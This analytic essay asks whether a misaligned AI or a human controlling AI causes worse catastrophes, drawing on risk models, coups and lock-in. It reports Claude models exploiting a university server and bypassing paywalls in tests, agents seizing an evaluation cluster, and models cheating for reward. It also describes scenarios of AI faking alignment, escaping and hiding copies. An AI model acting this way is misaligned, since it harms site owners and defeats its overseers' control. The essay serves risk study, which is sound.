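Once software can do some of the adapting, whether an attack has a controller may seem to matter more than whether that controller is a person or an AI. This idea extends the objection to the fire-and-forget view into a broader thesis with two parts. The substitution claim is that replacing a misaligned AI with a human controller does not change how severe a catastrophe becomes, if capability, resources, speed, access and aims stay the same. The steering claim is that severity depends mainly on whether there is an adaptive controller.

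Someone can accept substitution and reject steering. They might think that a nuclear strike would be equally terrible whether a general or an AI ordered it, and that it would be terrible even if nobody made another decision afterwards. Swapping the controller while keeping everything else the same tests substitution. Testing steering takes two kinds of case: catastrophes that need no controller once they have begun, and controllers that keep adapting but do little harm.

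### Misaligned coalitions

The strongest support for the substitution claim comes from *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the 2024 talk in which Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because AI systems are turning from tools into agents. A person misuses an agent by telling it to act by itself, and events then look much as they would if the AI had started on its own. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubts that people should classify threats by it.

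Ngo suggests using the term "misaligned coalition" instead, meaning a group of humans and AIs that is trying to grab power illegitimately. A terrorist group or a corporation that breaks the law could be one. In some coalitions, nobody may know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, and Ngo argues that people who work on technical safety or governance usually don't need to know.

Much of the technical work on misbehaving AI and malicious users overlaps. A company needs many of the same monitoring systems to watch for either, and looking for an AI that will abruptly change its behaviour is similar to looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model. But these similarities concern how to detect and stop a coalition, and two attacks that call for the same monitoring can do very different amounts of harm. Ngo's argument bears on severity only indirectly. If a coalition behaves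 the same way whoever leads it, the harm is probably similar too.

Ngo adds that the size and type of the actor matter a great deal. He thinks military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss them as something terrorists might build with an openly available AI model. States will have AI even if nobody releases a model openly, so someone who worries mainly about states might favour open models because they help defenders. The threat from misaligned AI also depends on its scale and who uses it. A system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one that a major military uses throughout its forces.

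This qualification fits the substitution claim, which already assumes equal resources and access. It is harder to reconcile with the steering claim, because a terrorist cell and an army are both adaptive controllers, but Ngo argues that they pose very different threats.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, the heads of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, or insiders could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy and hacking. A forum post about this work, also called *AI-enabled coups*, notes that these scenarios translate largely "like-for-like" to a takeover by AI, and that many of the same safeguards would help against both. It also mentions an earlier argument that rule by one person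 might be even worse than rule by AI. That argument is compatible with the substitution claim if it rests on the person having worse aims, because the substitution claim compares only controllers with the same aims.

### Catastrophes that need no steering

An engineered pandemic could continue after the people who released the pathogen had died or lost interest. In a nuclear war, leaders can choose what to fire next, but they cannot recall a ballistic missile, and the fires and fallout would follow without any further decision. A single large salvo could therefore be catastrophic even if nobody survived to order another. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally that the duration of an AI-driven process does not indicate how dangerous it is, since one brief action can have lasting consequences.

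A catastrophe can therefore happen without a continuing controller, but some of the worst outcomes may require one. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic way to regain influence over the future. They warn that evidence for severe harm is not evidence for any of these three outcomes.

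To cause human extinction, an AI would apparently have to take further action after society had begun to collapse. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues came to this view when they studied whether an AI could kill everyone. They concluded that firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to 100% lethality, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would still need a way to reach them.

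Their work on climate change is harder to reconcile with this conclusion. They found that a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The gases would persist for hundreds or thousands of years without anyone's help. An AI would need to organise their production and hide it from international monitors, so in this scenario most of the steering would come before the harm.

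Extinction is also an exception to the substitution claim. An AI could in principle continue until no humans were left, if it could maintain itself without them. A human group with the same aim would also have to kill its own members, and very few groups want that.

Permanent disempowerment comes closest to requiring a controller. If people keep trying to win back power, a dictator or an AI has to keep stopping them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an exception, in which institutions gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that people can no longer take them back. No person or AI would need to have planned it.

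### Adaptation without a controller

A pathogen can also adapt with nobody directing it, as the myxoma virus did in Australia. Scientists released the virus there in 1950 to control European rabbits, a pest settlers had introduced. The released strain killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. According to Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, it killed tens if not hundreds of millions of rabbits within a few months.

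The virus then became milder. Mosquitoes carried it from sores on sick rabbits, so a rabbit that lived longer could infect more of the others. If each sick rabbit infected one more every five days, a strain that killed in 10 days would produce two new infections, while a strain that killed in 20 days would produce four. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues, 2012) reports that slightly milder strains dominated in the wild within two years. They still killed between 90% and 99% of infected rabbits. Very mild strains did poorly because rabbits' immune systems cleared them quickly. For the next 30 years, most strains killed between 70% and 95% of laboratory rabbits in tests.

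Natural selection, like an adaptive controller, keeps what worked and discards what failed, but it has no aim and doesn't anticipate anything. It favours strains that spread, and these may be more or less deadly than earlier ones. As wild rabbits evolved resistance to the myxoma virus, the virus evolved too, and some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had.

The rabbits' case also had human controllers, who wanted the rabbits dead and could attack again. They kept releasing highly lethal virus, but milder strains took over anyway. Most attackers who released a contagious pathogen would have even less control over how it evolved. The rabbits also suffered enormous losses early on, before they or the virus had had much time to change, much as NotPetya did most of its damage before anyone could respond.

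### Controllers that do little harm

An adaptive controller is not enough to make harm severe. The scammers behind a dating scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia adapted to each victim, but by their own unverified account they made only thousands of dollars a day. At $5,000 a day, they would need almost 5,500 years to match the $10 billion of damage from NotPetya, which nobody steered.

An AI can also adapt without doing much harm. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), in most cases Claude could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

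One of these cases clearly involved a feedback loop. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. The model investigated, found a flaw in the university's server, used it to run commands there, and finished its calculations. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found a way to query a local government's property map directly and got data that the public normally has to pay for.

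Other cases in the same disclosure look more like ordinary mistakes. In one, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted an anonymous tip, written as someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Nothing had blocked the model, and it did not follow up. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

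Anthropic judged that all these incidents had minimal real-world impact. The company has an interest in that judgement, and the Philadelphia police called its two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip unacceptable. But the police also confirmed that the tip had gone to spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic knew of no customer data involved in any of the cases and considered them much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September.

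The adaptive cases did little harm, most likely because the models' goals were limited. Mythos Preview broke into a server to finish a calculation, and there is no sign that it tried to keep its access or use it for anything else. The models were also unusually easy to stop because Anthropic controlled the tests. It cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that blocked all the reported cases when it tried them, though new cases are harder to block than known ones. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* quotes Anthropic's warning that the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become more powerful.

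### The cases compared

A table makes it easier to see whether severity differs between steered and unsteered catastrophes, or between human and AI ones. It includes hypothetical cases because nobody has yet seen a takeover by AI or by people who control it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also sorts risks partly by whether a human or an AI causes them and whether the harm is intentional. In its scenario for a sudden loss of control, an AI can cause a catastrophe without intending to, as long as it is competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in one.

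| Case | Steered once under way? | Who or what began it | Typical harm | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating scam | Yes | People | Hundreds of victims a month | Account bans, police, victims who stop paying |
| AI-enabled coup (hypothetical) | Yes | People | A country or more loses self-government | Audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the best AI |
| Claude on the university's server | Yes | AI | Minimal, in Anthropic's judgement | The end of the task, or loss of internet access |
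| Takeover by a superhuman AI (hypothetical) | Yes | AI | Permanent disempowerment or extinction | Mainly action before anyone deploys it |
| NotPetya | No | People | More than $10 billion | Engineers isolating and repairing computers |
| Engineered pandemic (hypothetical) | No | People | Possibly millions of deaths or more | Isolation, vaccines, immunity |
| False police tip | No | AI | Very little | A spam filter |
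| Myxoma virus | No, but it evolved | People | At least tens of millions of rabbits | Resistance in rabbits, milder strains |

Large and small harms occur with and without steering, and with humans and AI. However, the very large steered harms in the table are hypothetical, while NotPetya and the myxoma virus caused enormous actual losses without steering.

### A graded version

A more defensible thesis is that severity depends on the controller's skill, loop time, reach, persistence and aims. The question then becomes how much the controller adds to severity, rather than whether there is one.

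Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar list for autonomous AI: what the system can do, how freely it may act, what it has access to, how long it keeps going and how well it anticipates other people's responses. They add the weakness of safeguards and treat the ability to recover separately. They give no formula for combining these factors, and they don't assume every factor must be high or that raising one always increases the danger. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) assesses what AI adds to an attack by speed, scale and depth, which correspond roughly to loop time and reach.

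A simple model shows how the same controller can matter a lot in one attack and hardly at all in another:

H = H₀ + (T/L) × p × h

H is the total harm, and H₀ is the harm from the first strike, which needs no further steering. T is how long the attacker can keep going and L is the loop time, so T/L is the number of later attempts. A share p of those attempts succeeds, and each success does harm h. A more persistent attacker has a larger T, and a more skilful one has a larger p. Greater reach can increase both H₀ and h.

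Suppose an attacker has time for 50 later attempts, and each success costs the victims $1 million. If the attacker sticks to a fixed plan, defenders soon recognise it and only 5% of the attempts succeed. If the attacker adapts, 30% succeed. An adaptive attacker with a tenth of the loop time can make 500 attempts in the same period.

| What follows the first strike | Total if the first strike does no damage | Total if the first strike does $100 million of damage |
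|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100 million |
| 50 attempts on a fixed plan | $2.5 million | $102.5 million |
| 50 adaptive attempts | $15 million | $115 million |
| 500 adaptive attempts | $150 million | $250 million |

When the first strike does no damage, adapting makes the later attempts six times as harmful. When the first strike does $100 million of damage, the same adaptation raises the total by only about 12%. Scams and hand-run ransomware are closer to the first case, and NotPetya is an extreme example of the second. The fastest attacker's advantage assumes that hurrying does not alert the defenders, which seems optimistic given how noisy the ARTEX attacks were.

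The model counts each successful attack as a separate, equal amount of harm and adds them up. In the terrorist campaigns Danzig describes, however, later attacks could do more damage than earlier ones. A simple sum also can't capture extinction, because an attack on the last isolated community would matter more than any number of earlier successes.

The controller's aims affect every part of the formula, though they do not appear in it. They determine what the controller counts as success and when it stops. A ransomware gang needs victims who can still pay, so it has a reason to limit the damage, while a group that wants to kill as many people as possible has no such reason. Greater skill can even reduce harm, because a skilful controller can avoid unwanted damage. Greater skill, speed and persistence make a catastrophe more severe only when the controller's aims require more harm or benefit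 from it.

The graded version is less striking than the original thesis, and it risks becoming a list of everything that could matter. But someone who accepts it would need to estimate how far the first strike reaches and how much the controller could add before defenders stop the attack. They can't assume that misuse is mild because the AI tool has no aims, or that an attack will be catastrophic because somebody is adapting it.

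### Controllers nobody chose

Risk depends on likelihood as well as severity, and a single figure can obscure the difference. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) illustrates this by using an older forecasting tournament to estimate both the annual chance of a genetically engineered pandemic, once such pandemics become possible, and the chance that one would cause extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

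| | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an engineered pandemic in a year | 0.08% | 0.58% |
| Chance that such a pandemic causes extinction | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Chance of extinction in a year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |

The specialists' estimate of the annual extinction risk was about 140 times that of the superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. The two groups differed by a factor of about seven on how likely a pandemic was and by a factor of about 20 on how likely it was to kill almost everyone, so most of the disagreement was about severity. These forecasts predate today's AI models, and they are more useful for showing the distinction between likelihood and severity than for estimating the current risk.

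The same distinction applies to misuse and misalignment. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each run a capable AI agent. Ten of them want to do serious harm with it, and each of the other 990 has a 5% chance that its agent is misaligned and will resist people who try to stop it. On average, misalignment adds about 50 harmful controllers to the 10 that people deliberately direct to do harm. Even if the substitution claim were exactly right, and each of the 60 did equal harm, misalignment would account for about five-sixths of the expected damage.

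These numbers are invented, and misuse would account for most of the damage if there were enough malicious organisations. But the example illustrates why misalignment could deserve special attention even if a misaligned AI were no worse than a human with the same abilities and aims. Laws and police already discourage people from choosing to do harm, but a misaligned AI could appear in an organisation where nobody wanted to harm anyone.

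Likelihood and severity can also become linked. Sienicki and Sienicki note that organisations using the same model may share its weaknesses. If the 990 organisations all ran one model, and the 5% chance applied to that model, the average number of misaligned agents would still be about 50, but there would be a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 990 at once.

### What it means to hold capability fixed

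People who worry most about misaligned AI can object that the substitution claim holds capability and speed fixed. They expect such an AI to be superhuman, thinking much faster and planning better than people, and they believe these advantages would make it so dangerous. Even if the claim is true when capability and speed are equal, it is little help in judging how much harm a real misaligned AI would do.

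One way to answer them is to give the human a superhuman AI as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do this when they compare a misaligned AI with people who control an aligned one, stipulating that both AIs could dominate humanity. They argue that anyone who accepts that the misaligned AI could disempower people should accept that whoever controls the aligned one could do so too. The comparison is fair because the two AIs are equally capable.

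In that comparison, however, the AI could do most of the adapting, while the humans supply little more than the aim. Their control also depends on a demanding kind of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI whose goals match people's current goals from one whose goals will keep matching them as they change. The first kind might stop following people who revised their plans. Those people would then have lost control of a superhuman system, and a case of misuse would have become one of misalignment.

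Substitution is also plausible at a much lower level of ability. A misaligned agent no more capable than a competent criminal with the same tools would probably do about as much harm if it had the criminal's aims and resources. The fire-and-forget view usually rests on a different comparison, between a criminal with a static AI tool and a future superhuman AI. They differ in capability and speed as well as in who is in control. The substitution claim therefore doesn't imply that they are equally dangerous, and a large difference in severity between them would not refute it.

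Misusers and misaligned AIs may be similarly capable if they appear at the same time, because people could be misusing the same generation of models that turns out to be misaligned. The difference in severity would then depend largely on how much the people in charge slowed or restrained the AI.

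## How does a human controller differ from a misaligned AI?

People slow an AI down when they check its work, as GTG-1002's operators did before each major step. A misaligned AI would not have to wait for approval. Other differences also affect a campaign's length and reach. There is plenty of evidence about how people run campaigns, but nobody has seen a misaligned AI run a long one. Most claims about such an AI are therefore conjecture based on its hardware, its training and a few short incidents.

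### Speed, copies and skill

Carlsmith gives physical reasons to expect a misaligned AI to have a short loop time. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles, roughly ten million times as many. Computers also don't tire, and an AI is much easier to copy than a brain. But a model needs a vast number of operations to produce one sentence, so these figures do not mean that it plans ten million times faster than a person.

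Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of the loop. Suppose a hacker spends 55 minutes deciding what to try and 5 minutes waiting for the result. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster cuts the loop from an hour to about 5 minutes, which allows 12 times as many attempts. If the attacker thinks for one day and then waits nine days for a laboratory result, the same AI cuts the loop only from ten days to about nine. The advantage is well supported for cyberattacks, where frameworks already work in hours or minutes. It is smaller when the attacker has to wait for cells to grow, goods to arrive or people to change their minds.

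The number of copies limits how many operations an AI can run in parallel. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a published version of his lectures on AI takeover, Christiano expects there could soon be billions of AI agents that outperform the best people at almost everything. But an escaped AI would have only the computers it could rent, steal or persuade someone to provide, while a large company or a state could run far more copies.

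Carlsmith grants in a footnote that companies are much more capable than individuals, especially at work that many people can do in parallel, but he thinks human abilities still limit them. However many people a gang hires, its planner can be no better than the best one it can recruit, whereas an AI could staff a whole organisation with copies of its best planner. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could also form groups and invent technology, so those advantages would not be unique to people. But copies are likely to share blind spots, and ARTEX agents seem to have overwritten one another's work, which suggests that coordination is not automatic.

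The strongest argument that a rogue AI is more dangerous than a person misusing the same model is that the person may lack the skill to cause a catastrophe with it, while the AI could cause one by itself. A person who wants to build a weapon with a model's help has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and solve whatever the model cannot. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists struggled with this kind of judgement. A rogue AI could supply the judgement itself. It might earn money, attract a cult, train the members and direct their work for six months, drawing on tens of thousands of its own answers.

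This scenario is conjecture and assumes the AI can keep a large project secret and on course for months. The difference in skill also disappears if a person can give the whole project to the same AI and the AI obeys.

### Secrecy and helpers

Any human helper might expose the plan. Suppose each has a 2% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that n helpers keep it secret for a year is then 0.98ⁿ.

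| Helpers | Chance of a year without exposure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 500 | 0.004% |

A leader who replaced 450 of 500 helpers with loyal AI systems would raise the chance of keeping the plan secret from almost zero to about one in three. These figures are only illustrative because real helpers influence one another, but they show why needing helpers limits human conspiracies so much.

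Some human conspiracies succeed anyway. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973. The armed forces ended 46 years of democratic rule by overthrowing President Salvador Allende, six months after his coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44%. The paper suggests that an AI could one day organise something similar through remote coordination, with few warning signs. However, the Chilean officers already commanded troops, while an AI would have to persuade soldiers to obey it or gain control of weapons that do not need soldiers.

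A misaligned AI might be able to hide without accomplices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that such an AI could pretend to be aligned during and after training, then gain power. But developers can record everything an AI does on their computers and read some of its reasoning, which no police force can do with a human suspect. They would lose this advantage if the AI escaped. It might then run in data centres that nobody could find, or spread copies of itself across the internet. Shutting down the internet would be enormously costly and might only delay the AI.

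In a recent incident known as the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. The incident therefore gives some evidence of what agents can already do, but weaker evidence of whether they would keep fighting people who tried to stop them.

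### Arrest, access and when to stop

Arrests cut Aum's campaign short. Police can also use people's needs as leverage, for example by offering a gang member a shorter sentence for informing on the others. Nobody can imprison an AI or threaten its family, but it needs electricity and working chips, and its developers can shut it down or retrain it.

The prospect of being shut down might partly deter a misaligned AI. If it would lose everything by failing, it has a reason to wait until success is likely. If it can achieve most of its goals by cooperating with people, it has less reason to attempt a takeover. Hidden copies would weaken this deterrent because some of them could survive a failed attempt. Deterrence is also weak against people whose government protects them, such as intelligence officers working from their home country.

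Many misusers are vulnerable because they depend on somebody else's model. Suppose a plan requires 100 dangerous requests to a company's model, and the company has a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. This assumes that the chances are independent, but a disguise that works once may keep working. Attackers who run a model on their own computers avoid the company's monitoring.

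Even skilled outsiders can find it hard to reach the most capable models. GTG-50020, the criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model, failed in more than a dozen attempts to get access to it. A misaligned unreleased model would already be inside the company and would not need to break in.

Human campaigns often have a natural stopping point. A ransomware gang may leave a victim alone after payment, and a government may end a campaign once it gets a concession. If a misaligned AI seeks power for the reasons Carlsmith gives, it might never have enough. But a misaligned AI could also have a limited objective, as with the Claude model that broke into a university's server to finish a calculation.

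Some people never have enough either. In the online replies collected under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant describes people's satisfaction as the logarithm of their wealth. On this model, going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much satisfaction as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Each extra dollar matters less than the one before, but the desire for more never reaches zero.

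The model also implies that a human controller would be cautious. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth would never stake all of it on a chance to double it, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would take that bet with a 51% chance of winning. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would value resources this way, and real dictators have sometimes gambled everything.

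### When the human controller runs a state

States are the most powerful human controllers, and comparing a misaligned AI only with a criminal gang leaves them out. A state has territory, an army, tax revenue and the legal authority to command companies and arrest opponents. It can build data centres openly, whereas an escaped AI would have to steal or trade for what it needs, or ally itself with a government. Martin rates AI-related war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, partly because it is already clear how wars can cause massive destruction.

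*Against Against Handover*, an essay on whether AI should hold positions of power, argues that democracy survives partly because a would-be tyrant needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to enforce orders. If AI could replace both, a president or a small group might no longer need other people's cooperation.

Autocrats also face the problem that their most capable subordinates are their most dangerous rivals. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, autocrats have usually chosen loyalty over competence and governed badly as a result. AI could let them monitor their subordinates more closely or do without them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But the officials it monitored still had enough power to resist, and under their pressure local governments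 began to withdraw it in 2019.

Plans to replace officials are more ambitious but less tested. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. Even if these plans work, a ruler will still need some engineers to run the systems, and each engineer may have more power to disobey than each replaced official had.

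The AI systems might also refuse. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the document that sets out Claude's values, in which Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Some human soldiers may refuse while others obey, but copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so a coup leader could lose the whole army at once. That risk gives coup leaders a strong reason to train the systems themselves or build in secret loyalties, as in the scenarios for AI-enabled coups.

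### Whether a human takeover could be worse

Both kinds of controller might take over completely, and the harm would then depend on what they did with their power. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AI to be honest and kind and can monitor it more closely than any society monitors its members.

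Only some AI systems and some people would seize power, so comparing the average AI with the average person is misleading. Suppose people's values score 4, 5 or 6 out of 10 and AI systems' values score 1, 7 or 10, with each score equally likely within its group. AI systems average 6 and people average 5. But if only those scoring below 5 seize power, the human ruler scores 4 and the AI ruler scores 1. Greater uncertainty about an AI's values can therefore make an AI takeover worse than a human one, even if the average AI has better values than the average person.

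Davidson acknowledges this problem but thinks it is less serious than it looks. Whether an AI seizes power may depend more on its willingness to accept limits than on how good its other values are, so a takeover might show only that training had failed to make it cooperative. The people most likely to seize power may be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some might hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. But he suggests that a ruler who no longer feared rivals might behave better, since many cruel acts serve to gain or keep power.

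Several replies challenge Davidson's optimism about AI values. One objection is that systems trained by trial and error often learn goals very different from those their trainers intended, and people might not be able to recognise the goals of a much more advanced system. Davidson also worried that future training would reward completing tasks more than kindness. Christiano's 2026 account adds to this worry by describing models that pursue high scores, increasingly lie and cheat to get them, and sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. Davidson's description of AI systems as "really nice and ethical" in early 2025 is therefore a weak guide to the values of an AI that seizes power.

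People also disagree about whether a human controller would be less likely than a misaligned AI to cause extinction. Hardly any competent people want humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unfamiliar goals might have no use for people. Some reply that past conquerors needed other people, and that nobody knows how a ruler who could replace everyone with AI would behave. Others expect that even a tyrant would want human admiration, love or fear, and might not accept these from machines. People who survived under such a tyrant would also have some chance of regaining their freedom, which extinction would rule out.

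An AI takeover seems worse in expectation than a human one because of the risk of extinction and the uncertainty about AI goals, although a sadistic human ruler could be worse than an indifferent AI. These are differences in aims, so they are not evidence against the substitution claim.

### Making power last

Human dictatorships have so far ended, as Chile's did when the country returned to civilian rule in 1990, less than 17 years after the coup. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power alone does not prove permanent disempowerment, because that claim also requires an explanation of why every available means of correction would fail.

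*Against Against Handover* observes that defenders of freedom have to win every time because a would-be dictator has to win only once. After a takeover, however, the dictator has to survive every challenge. If the chance of losing power is r every year, the chance of keeping it for n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Annual chance of losing power | Still in power after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
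|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even a very stable regime will eventually fall unless its rulers, human or AI, keep reducing the annual risk of collapse or remove nearly all of its causes.

Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, cannot determine their successors' values and cannot build institutions that reliably follow their wishes. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how advanced AI might remove these limits. A ruler with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, could train one to understand and enforce a constitution. The AGI would control the military and police robots, and the ruler would store copies of its weights in several places. As the working version learned, the government could restart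 the original to check whether the working version had drifted from its purpose.

Rulers might also extend their own lives or train AI systems to imitate them. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later ruler might not need surveillance if most of the population were AI systems designed to support the regime. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values far into the future.

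A misaligned AI would begin with some of these advantages, since it does not age and can store copies of itself. But new experience might change its goals if its values consist of many habits and rules of thumb, as people's seem to. It would also need to ensure that any more capable successor shared its goals. A human ruler faces the same difficulty earlier, because the plan depends on an AI that faithfully serves the ruler.

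Outside powers could still interfere with either kind of regime. Forethought thinks permanent control would be easier for a single dominant world power, or for a country too well defended to invade. Martin rates a stable, expanding totalitarian state as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. These ratings are initial judgements and give limited guidance about a world where rulers no longer need human soldiers.

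*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated Earth would not keep control forever, because it would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a fair reason to avoid the word "permanent", but it makes little practical difference to anyone living under the regime.

### As AI does more of the work

Human controllers can gain many of an AI's advantages by delegating to one. Some differences then shrink quickly, while others depend on what kind of human is in charge.

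| Difference | Effect of delegating more to AI |
|---|---|
| Loop time | Shrinks, unless people insist on reviewing decisions |
| Parallel operations | Shrinks, and a state may have more computers than an escaped AI |
| Skill | Shrinks if the AI can plan as well as advise |
| Secrecy and helpers | Shrinks as AI replaces people who might talk or refuse |
| Exposure to arrest | Remains for criminals, but matters less for rulers who control the police |
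| Access to a model | Remains for people who rely on a company, but not for those who run their own |
| Stopping point | Remains, because delegating the work does not change what the person wants |
| Lifespan | Remains until people can live much longer or leave a faithful AI in charge |

A human controller has to trust the AI more as they delegate more to it. A coup leader cannot easily ask other people to watch the AI systems, since most people would oppose the coup. To move quickly and secretly, the leader may also have to remove safeguards and follow plans that nobody has checked. A misaligned AI could take advantage of this by helping an ambitious person gain power while increasing its own influence.

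Such an AI might leave the leader in office for a while, because foreign governments and the public would find a human ruler easier to accept. This would look like a successful human takeover to outsiders, and perhaps to the leader, until the leader gave an order the AI would not follow.

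## How should risk assessments and defences treat an attacker who reacts?

Any adaptive controller, human or AI, can look at a new defence before deciding what to do next. Event trees, a common way of assessing risk, leave this out. They break a possible disaster into steps, assign a probability to each outcome of a step, and multiply the probabilities along every path. For example, if a pump has a 1% chance of failing in a year and its backup has a 10% chance of failing when the pump does, the chance of losing both is 0.1%. Analysts then multiply each path's probability by the harm at its end and add up the results.

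Assigning fixed probabilities works well for machinery, because a pump does not fail more often when somebody buys a better backup. But a saboteur who hears about the backup may attack something else. If experts estimate a 75% chance that an attacker will choose a certain route, the estimate may be right when they make it and wrong as soon as someone defends the route.

### The dispute over the 2006 assessment

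In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment that used an event tree to rank 28 biological agents. Dozens of experts estimated probabilities for steps in the tree, such as the terrorists' choice of target and agent. DHS intended the ranking to guide spending on biodefence.

The department asked a National Research Council committee to review the assessment. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), the committee objected that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage each choice would do. Terrorists may respond to security by turning to more vulnerable targets, as some did after airports installed metal detectors. The committee advised against basing any decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected this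 and other faults.

Five of its members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), argue in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the same method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as the target and aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small figure.

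Multiplying small probabilities can be sound, since a tree with thousands of paths should give each one only a small share of the total risk. But it is a mistake to assume that attackers choose among the paths at random. Suppose a tree assigns equal probability to 1,000 forms of attack, one of which would kill 3,000 people while each of the others would kill 10. The average is about 13 deaths per attack, but an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, and can tell the forms apart, will choose the one that kills 3,000.

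The committee proposed several models that work out the attacker's choice instead of asking experts for its probability. In one, the defender makes investments too large to hide, the attacker sees them and picks the attack with the most expected damage, and the defender then limits the damage using what those investments provided. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) presents a defender-attacker-defender model of this kind that also includes uncertainty about whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. Parnell and colleagues tried the model on an illustrative bioterrorism problem and concluded that treating an attacker's choices as random hazards can understate risks and change their ranking. They used invented data, so the result shows what can go wrong with an event tree but not how far off the 2006 ranking was.

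Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They start from a common formula:

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S|A) is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and C is the harm from a successful attack. They agree that P(A) is the hardest part to estimate and that attackers adapt. But they argue that every probability depends on what people know at the time, so analysts can estimate P(A) for the current defences and again when the defences change. They recommend showing decision-makers both estimates, because it is almost impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it.

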